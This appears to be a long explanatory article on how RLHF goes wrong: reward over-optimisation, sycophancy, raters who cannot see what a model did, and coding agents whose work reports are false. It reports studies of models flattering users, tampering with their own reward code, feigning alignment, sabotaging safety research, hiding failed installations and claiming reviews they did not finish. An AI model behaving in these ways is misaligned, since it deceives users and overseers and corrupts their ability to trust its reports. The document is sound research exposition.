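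A KL penalty automatically limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it brought no measurable improvement over stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of whether a penalty or an early stop had limited it. At a given distance, the penalty raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

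KL divergence is also a crude measure of what has changed. In the jargon example, a change with a KL divergence of less than 0.5 made a habit more than three times as common. Other changes to a policy can produce a large KL divergence without affecting quality at all.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose that, among the starting policy's responses, a score above *t* turns up with probability 1/t². A new policy behaves exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 responses it gives one with a score of a million. Its average score rises by 10 points. The starting probability of such a response was about one in a trillion, so the cost is

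KL ≈ 0.00001 × ln(0.00001 / 0.000000000001) = 0.00016

The penalty is negligible, and 99.999% of the responses are no better than they were. A policy that chose still rarer and more extreme responses could raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence shrank towards zero. If the probability of a score above *t* fell as e^−t instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

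Switching to best-of-N, which simply selects high-scoring responses, does not avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, the most extreme scores are nearly all errors, so the selected responses are only of average quality.

If errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then in theory loosening the penalty raises quality indefinitely. But real errors are often tied to features such as length, and Gao and colleagues saw quality fall without any sign of the extreme scores that heavy-tailed errors can produce.

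Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open preference models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for a chatbot's responses looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result. They also searched for strings of text that the 7-billion-parameter model would score as highly as possible. A policy that gave the best string as 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points. This kind of failure therefore seems unlikely with those two models, though the tests examined the scores rather than the errors in them, and other sources of reward could behave differently. Developers can also guard against it by capping the score.

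### Combining several preference models

A developer can score each response with several preference models, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea in Gao and colleagues' setting. The developer can train on the average score or, more cautiously, on the lowest.

| Invented example | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
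|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer that exploits a flaw in two models | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer that exploits a flaw in all three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the scores still ranks the second answer above the sound one, while using the lowest score ranks it below. Neither method catches the third answer. Like a panel of AI graders, an ensemble mainly protects against the quirks of individual models.

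Evidence on whether combining preference models helps is mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined preference models from successive rounds of training. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this and performed about as well as averaging their scores.

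### Fresh judgements on the current policy

To keep the preference model up to date as the policy changes, developers can collect judgements on the policy's latest responses, retrain the preference model and optimise the policy again.

The reinforcement learning curve gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, and each round starts a fresh curve with the same coefficients. The total gain is then

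k × (d/k) × (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k

The last term is the benefit of the fresh judgements. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b·d, and so does going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues offered this only as a projection, because the coefficients might change between rounds.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the raters. Each round added judgements on responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, pushing the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove its gold score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive in that range. Training the preference model on the judgements from all rounds worked better than training it on only the newest judgements or on a fixed-size sample. For most methods, the gains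 shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The starting point for each round also mattered, and returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a newer preference model. A developer who over-optimises a policy may therefore do better to discard it than to try to repair it.

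These models are tiny by current standards. The gold model also supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment could show the preference model coming to agree with the gold model but could not reveal a fault in the gold model's own judgement. With human raters, each new round would reinforce any such fault by adding more labels that contain it.

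## When raters prefer agreement and praise

When raters reward agreement or praise that the evidence doesn't support, training can make the model sycophantic. The problem is worst when the user is wrong, because the more agreeable response is then also less accurate.

### Forms of sycophancy

Agreement with a factual mistake is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure. The user may state the mistake outright or build it into a question. A model may also give the right answer and then drop it when the user replies "Are you sure?" Other forms include echoing a user's politics and overpraising mediocre work.

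When a model gives a wrong answer to a mistaken user, the cause may be ignorance or sycophancy. To tell them apart, researchers usually ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint about what the user believes. If the model answers correctly only when asked neutrally, it evidently had the knowledge but deferred to the user.

Personal advice is harder to test because it has no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term *social sycophancy* for affirming a user's actions, outlook or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user even though it disagrees with them. To test for this, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' replies with other people's.

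### Early evidence from preference data

The standard early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. They took existing human comparisons of responses, had a language model label each response's features, and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

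Sharma and colleagues also had people and preference models choose between correct answers and convincingly written sycophantic ones. People usually chose the correct answer, but both people and models chose the sycophantic one often enough to matter, and people did so more often when the misconception was harder to spot. Some of this preference may therefore come from raters who don't know the right answer and find the agreeable one plausible. The study tested assistants from 2023, but later researchers still use its test questions.

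### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, on three collections of personal messages. They measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

| Messages | Number | Models endorse the user | People endorse the user |
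|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community blamed | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | 47% | not measured |

The paper's headline claim is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a phrase the news agency AP repeated, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. A preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title lists the rate for each model. These rates average 87.4%, compared with 39.1% for people, a gap of 48 points, so models endorsed users more than twice as often. If the increase had been 49% in relative terms, models would have endorsed only about 58% of the advice-seekers whose actions they clearly judged (39% × 1.49). For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate is zero by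 construction.

The 87% excludes responses that took no explicit stance, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's responses to the advice requests and 69% of the human replies. About 12% of all human replies were explicit endorsements, compared with about 18% of Claude's and 39% of GPT-5's. By this measure, two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were no more affirming than people. The human replies were mostly top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

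The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The collection contains only posts whose author the community blamed, and the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model guessing at random would also have sided with the author about half the time. The models often disagreed with the community, but not necessarily because they favoured the person who asked.

Models differed most on the harmful or dishonest acts, with endorsement rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. In an example Cheng described in KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a user had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour just to see them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others said the user was setting a boundary. All the models had some form of training after pretraining, so the wide spread suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably.

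### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised the author's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received affirming replies and people who received critical ones.

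| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to make amends fell by half a point. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

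People nevertheless trusted the affirming model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. The replies changed people's judgement of the conflict by about as much whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written them, although people rated replies higher when told a person had written them. Few seemed to notice the flattery. When participants described the live chat in their own words, 7% of those with the affirming model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical one.

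The last column of the table matters most for training, because preference models learn from judgements like these quality ratings. Raters scored the flattering reply higher even in the imagined conflicts, where they had no real stake. Paid annotators judging other people's conversations might therefore reward flattery too, though the raters in this study had been told to put themselves in the author's place.

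The experiments had no neutral condition. They compared a model that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side, so they don't show whether people would prefer flattery to a balanced reply that acknowledges their feelings and also asks about the other person's. The critical model may have made people more willing to apologise, which would explain some of the difference between the two conditions. In the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, where an apology wasn't always due. Participants reported their intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person.

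### From raters' choices to a sycophantic policy

A taste for agreement among raters doesn't automatically make the trained policy more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out when it does. They consider prompts that reveal a user's false belief and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that don't, called corrections here. At optimisation pressure β, RLHF ideally multiplies each response's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales. Let *p* be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree. Let *A* be the average multiplier among agreeing responses and *C* the average among corrections. After training,

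share that agrees = p·A / (p·A + (1 − p)·C)

The share of agreeing responses rises exactly when *A* is larger than *C*, that is, when they are over-represented among the high-scoring responses. If *A* is twice *C*, a policy that agreed 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2% of the time. So a policy that almost never gives way to the user changes little in absolute terms.

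Best-of-N works the same way, but with a different multiplier. If a response scores higher than a fraction *u* of the policy's responses, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N − 1). With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median response is almost never selected. The effect on agreement therefore depends mainly on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring responses.

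When β is small, e^(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, so comparing *A* and *C* amounts to comparing average scores. Weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections.

The average scores depend on the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response beats another with probability *P*, the gap between their scores is the *log-odds* of winning:

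score gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the preference model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, taken over all pairs of one agreeing response and one correction. This average can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with a user, and raters compare each with the same correction.

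| Invented example | Chance of beating the correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine agreeing responses | 60% | +0.41 |
| The tenth agreeing response | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average of all ten | 54% | −0.09 |

Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.09 points below the correction's. Nine of the ten agreeing responses win narrowly, but the tenth loses heavily enough to outweigh them, perhaps because it endorses something so obviously dangerous that almost every rater rejects it. Optimising weakly for these scores therefore makes agreement slightly rarer.

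Stronger optimisation reverses the result. If half of the starting policy's responses agree, the formula gives an agreeing share of 49.9% at β = 0.05, but the share returns to 50% at about β = 0.1 and rises to 57% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 2. Once training has nearly eliminated the tenth response, its terrible score has no further effect, while the other nine keep becoming more common relative to the correction. Shapira and colleagues warn in general terms that the direction of the change can flip as optimisation gets stronger. Even if corrections score higher on average, a developer can't conclude that heavy training will be safe.

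For average log-odds to match average scores exactly, the preference model must also be able to reproduce the raters' choices, and sometimes no set of scores can. The researchers prove that agreement still has the higher average score if its average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the model's error. For example, if all win rates and predictions lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. A uniform win rate of 56% for agreement would be enough.

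### Why raters might favour agreement

Raters may find a response that agrees with the user kinder, or less embarrassing for the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the misconception and so think the correction is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because that person always shares the beliefs expressed in the prompt. If they are right, using independent raters would help, though many would still share misconceptions that most people hold.

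A bias towards agreement doesn't favour either side of a debate. If raters rewarded conservative answers to conservative users and progressive answers to progressive ones, the preference model would learn to score agreement highly. Balancing the political views in the dataset would not correct this.

### Do real preference models reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers from Sharma and colleagues' test set. Some prompts included a tentative wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available preference models then scored all the responses.

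The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and for slightly more when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these preference models have not simply learned to reward agreement. But they score the wrong response higher on a large minority of questions that have a definite answer.

The researchers then tested whether the gap in average scores predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher and ran best-of-N with a policy that had not written the scored responses. As N grew, this policy agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. A policy trained with PPO also agreed more often than its starting model across all the prompts.

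This supports the theory's prediction about direction but is weaker evidence of how sycophantic an ordinary policy will become. The 128 responses were written to instructions, half agreeing with the user and half correcting them, whereas an ordinary policy might correct the user almost every time, or agree in ways that the instructions didn't produce.

### Penalising agreement

If agreement scores too highly, a developer can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic:

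penalty = (1/β) × ln(A / C), or zero if C is at least as large as A

In the example with ten agreeing responses, *A* is 1.35 times *C* at β = 1, so the penalty is ln 1.35, or 0.30 points. Subtracting this penalty from the reward of every agreeing response keeps the share of agreement at 50%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary RLHF would produce. In that sense, it keeps as much as possible of what the policy learned from the raters. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy the starting model already had.

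Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy constant on average. Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, and the penalty must apply only where the user is wrong. A developer can look up the answer to a trivia question but has no answer key for checking a user's account of a quarrel. The policy could also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as adopting the user's framing without endorsing the claim.

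Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a signal for agreement from the score and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It is unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF better than cruder corrections. Anyone testing it would also have to check for side effects, since subtracting points for length made one model more confident and less accurate.

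### Other remedies

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, review several alternatives. Wei and colleagues (2023) trained on artificial examples in which the user's opinion has no connection to the right answer, so that the model would learn to ignore the opinion. Such training can reduce a model's general ability, so Chen and colleagues adjusted only the parts of the network they had identified as responsible for sycophancy. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and modify the network's internal activity as it answers.

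The wording of a prompt also affects how sycophantic a model is. In a working paper, the UK's AI Security Institute found that turning a user's assertion into a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University told AP that models become more sycophantic the more emphatic the user is. Rephrasing a prompt requires no retraining, but it leaves the preference model's bias in place.

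Mytsyk and colleagues themselves replace the raters with a scoring rule called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The policy produces a group of responses to a true/false question, and each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the group's answers will split. An answer earns points for being more common than the group predicted:

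information score = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. Each response also gets a second score, which is higher the closer its own prediction is to the actual split. The sum of the two scores is the reward for training with GRPO.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, and every response predicts that 80% of the group will answer "true", but only 60% do. Answering "true" scores ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29, and answering "false" scores ln(0.4 / 0.2) = +0.69. All the predictions are the same, so the second score doesn't affect the comparison. The honest minority scores higher than the sycophantic majority, whereas a reward for agreeing with the majority would have reinforced the sycophancy.

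On the researchers' true/false benchmark, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were about as good as those from training on artificial examples or adjusting selected parts of the network, both of which require correct answers to train on. The method needs neither correct answers nor human preferences, but it uses much more computing power.

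The reward is calculated without checking whether an answer is correct, so it can only bring out what the model already believes. If the model shares the user's misconception, its honest answer will be wrong too. The mathematical guarantee applies to very large groups and assumes that each response behaves like a strategic player with a private opinion, which is a strong idealisation of text sampled from one network. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so there is no obvious way to apply it to feedback on a poem, or to the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, where sycophancy is hardest for users to recognise.

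### Does flattery lead to worse conduct?

A model rewarded for flattery might learn only to flatter, or it might learn something broader, such as doing whatever raises the score. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* with a series of training tasks that rewarded progressively worse behavior. In the early tasks, a model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views or flattering the user. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The final test gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward.

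Training on the earlier tasks made models more likely to exploit the later ones. After training on the whole series, models occasionally rewrote their own reward code, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining them to stop exploiting the early tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The models that tampered with their reward had also practised falsifying checklists, which is much closer to tampering than flattery is, so the result doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering.

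In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including pretending to share its developers' goals and sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

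One fair criticism is that both settings were artificial. Denison and colleagues ordered their tasks from mild to serious misconduct, and Anthropic chose tasks it knew were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat. Such experiments can show that misconduct can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training. The Anthropic study also concerns programs that fool automatic tests, so it applies to flattery only by analogy.

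One of Anthropic's remedies suggests that the analogy may be loose. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The spread seems to have depended on the model learning to cheat while seeing cheating as forbidden. Flattery rarely breaks an explicit instruction, and a model may learn it as ordinary politeness, in which case it could be less likely to lead to wider misconduct. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on ordinary preference data with different amounts of flattery, then comparing their behavior on tasks unrelated to pleasing a user.

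## When raters cannot see what the model did

OpenAI used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, but the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth.

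The raters had only partial observability, because the camera image didn't show whether the hand was touching anything. Raters of language models often have the same problem. An AI *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or searching the web, may take hundreds of steps, while the rater reads only its final message. Partial observability doesn't include cases where raters can see everything but have too little time to check it.

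### Judging by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns in this situation. In their model, whatever the policy does has a true value in points. The rater sees only the observations it leaves behind, such as a log file, and forms a belief that gives each possible explanation a probability. The rater then judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

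apparent value = sum of [believed probability of an explanation × true value if it is correct]

If a rater reads a log and thinks there is a 70% chance that the model succeeded, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that it failed, worth −10, the work appears to be worth 7 − 3 = 4 points. The rater sees that same value whether the model succeeded or failed.

The rater chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their apparent values instead of their true ones. If the same events always produce the same observations, a preference model trained on unlimited data learns these apparent values, up to an additive constant. Training on the preference model's scores, or using DPO on the same choices, then favours the policy whose work looks best on average.

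Lang and colleagues describe the rater's mistakes with two quantities:

overestimation error = apparent value − true value, or zero if this is negative

underestimation error = true value − apparent value, or zero if this is negative

Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy can therefore look better without doing better work, either by making the rater overestimate it more or underestimate it less. It shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it does worse work than the best policy but has a lower average underestimation error, typically because it gives up some value to show the rater what it did.

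In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it is overjustification. The child really is cleaning, but the detours make the job take longer and disturb the parents, who are trying to watch television. Neither definition requires intent to deceive, since a policy can arrive at such behaviour by trial and error.

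### Why training leads to one or the other

The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that RLHF has found a policy that looks as good as possible to the rater. If this policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal to the rater, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals overestimation minus underestimation, by the equation above. The RLHF policy looks better than the truly best policy but does worse work, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that does worse work is overjustification.

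The theorem doesn't say how much value is lost. It also describes a fully optimised policy, whereas developers usually stop training earlier.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers. It earns 10 more if it installs CUDA successfully and loses 5 if the installation fails. After installing the drivers, the agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If it hides a failure, it loses a further *r* points, because the user dislikes concealment.

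The rater sees only the log. A normal installation records success or failure, but a hidden failure leaves no message, and neither does skipping CUDA. Let *h* be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA. The apparent value of such a silent log is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h × (5 + r)

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better as long as 1 − h × (5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

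h < 5 / (5 + r)

With *r* = 1, the value in the paper's main experiments, hiding benefits the model until the rater is 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With *r* = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. If the rater doesn't mind concealment (*r* = 0), hiding benefits the model unless the rater is certain. The chance that the installation works does not affect the threshold, because hiding changes the log only after a failure.

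The table shows the average values when *r* = 1, the installation works half the time and the rater's suspicion is 50%.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Skip CUDA | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. The agent succeeds in installing CUDA just as often as an honest one would, but the user doesn't find out when the installation fails.

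### When the rater is too suspicious

Raising the rater's suspicion helps here, but it can do harm when the installation is unlikely to work. If the chance of success is only 10%, the best choice is to skip CUDA, which has a true value of 1 point. But skipping it leaves a silent log, and a rater with 90% suspicion gives that log an apparent value of −4.4. Installing CUDA normally has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, where the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, only because the log will show that it isn't hiding anything.

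However suspicious raters are, RLHF doesn't lead to the right choice in this case. When the installation fails, hiding errors produces the same log as skipping the installation, and when it works, the log shows a success. Hiding errors therefore always looks better than skipping, as long as the installation has some chance of working.

The second example involves needless logs. After installing Python, the agent can install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a silent log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can also turn on a full log, which proves a success, but the user would rather not read it. A successful installation earns 5 points, or 4 with the full log, and a failure loses 1. The table assumes a 50% chance of success and counts only points after Python is installed. Trust is the probability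 the rater gives to a quiet success when the log is silent.

| After installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the full log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the rater is distrustful, RLHF trains the agent to install NumPy with a log the user doesn't want. Once trust reaches 30%, RLHF instead trains the agent not to install NumPy at all, because the agent gets credit for a silent log without risking a visible failure. At no level of trust does RLHF select the quiet installation that the user would prefer.

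Of these two mistakes, the full log loses half a point and skipping NumPy loses two. Filan suggests that overjustification may even be useful to someone worried about what an AI system is doing, since it keeps them informed. The points for completing the task don't include that benefit.

### Why knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected true values. A developer who knew how the rater interprets each log could try to infer the true values from the choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes fails, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

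In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Suppose the rater believes that the agent used the hiding command in 20% of successes. Now add 4 points to the value of a success with the hiding command, and subtract 1 point from the value of a normal success. The rater's average for that log changes by

0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0

A rater with these altered values would make exactly the same choices, but a policy trained on the altered values would hide errors. At a 50% chance of success, hiding would be worth 5 points and installing normally 3, whereas under the true values hiding is worth 3 and installing normally 3.5.

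In general, the choices reveal the true values only up to a constant and up to changes like this one, which average out to zero for every possible observation and can be produced by giving each state of the computer a fixed number of points. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. More data of the same kind can't remove it, and in one of their examples, a wrong guess gives a worse policy than ignoring the problem.

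The NumPy task has no ambiguity. Total value is the sum of the points for each step, so the rater's judgements of logs with only one explanation show what skipping NumPy is worth, and the judgement of the silent log then shows what a quiet installation is worth.

To test the idea, Lang and colleagues simulated a rater and trained policies both with and without a model of the rater's beliefs.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF | With the beliefs modelled | Best choice |
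|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install normally |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install normally | Skip | Skip |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with full log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the raters' beliefs restored the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity was still there, so the theory accounts for only the two NumPy successes.

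### How realistic the assumptions are

The simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly, which is never true of a real rater. People's beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about the few features that matter to them. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

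The theory also assumes a rater who calculates expected values and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous. They expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as the ones the theory predicts, which is reasonable but unproven.

A less obvious assumption is that the rater doesn't know which policy produced the work. A perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing any of its work. Real raters fall between knowing nothing about the policy and knowing it exactly. For instance, if audits showed them how often silent logs conceal failures, they could better judge how suspicious to be.

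The experiments are also very small. Each task has only a few possible states, and the preference model was trained on every pair of outcomes with exact choice probabilities. An algorithm then computed the policy that this model scored highest. A language model trained on noisy judgements may never find the policy that looks best, or may find tricks that these tasks don't allow.

The paper's theory is too optimistic about language models because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. Under that assumption, an agent can suppress an error message but can't lie about it. Real agents write their own accounts of what they did, and those accounts can be false.

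### Agents that report work they did not do

Models' accounts of their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The sessions came from developers who had agreed to share their logs publicly, so the rate may differ in other sessions.

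Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Outright invention was less common, and many false claims accompanied genuine edits and passing tests. One agent ran a code checker but filtered out everything except a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The filter had the same effect as the hiding command in the CUDA example, though nothing in the case shows that the agent intended this.

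In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the problem under controlled conditions. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. Every collection fitted within the proprietary models' input limits. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. They also planted defects to see what incomplete reviews missed.

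| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Four in five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The agents that reported the omission missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was partial. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate work to helper agents, more reviews were complete, and false claims of a complete review fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

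These rates don't apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. A language model also classified which reports were misleading, although the list of unopened files came directly from the records.

There is less evidence about agents that do research, and the closest comes from the proof reviews. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, in which case it was careless rather than trying to look successful.

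Agents can also fabricate a result when the task is impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that created a fake version of a file they were supposed to download and then reported the task complete. GPT-5 often created such a file too, but consistently stated that the contents were synthetic. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to reduce deception, which the researchers consider the likely reason.

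### Is training on approval the cause?

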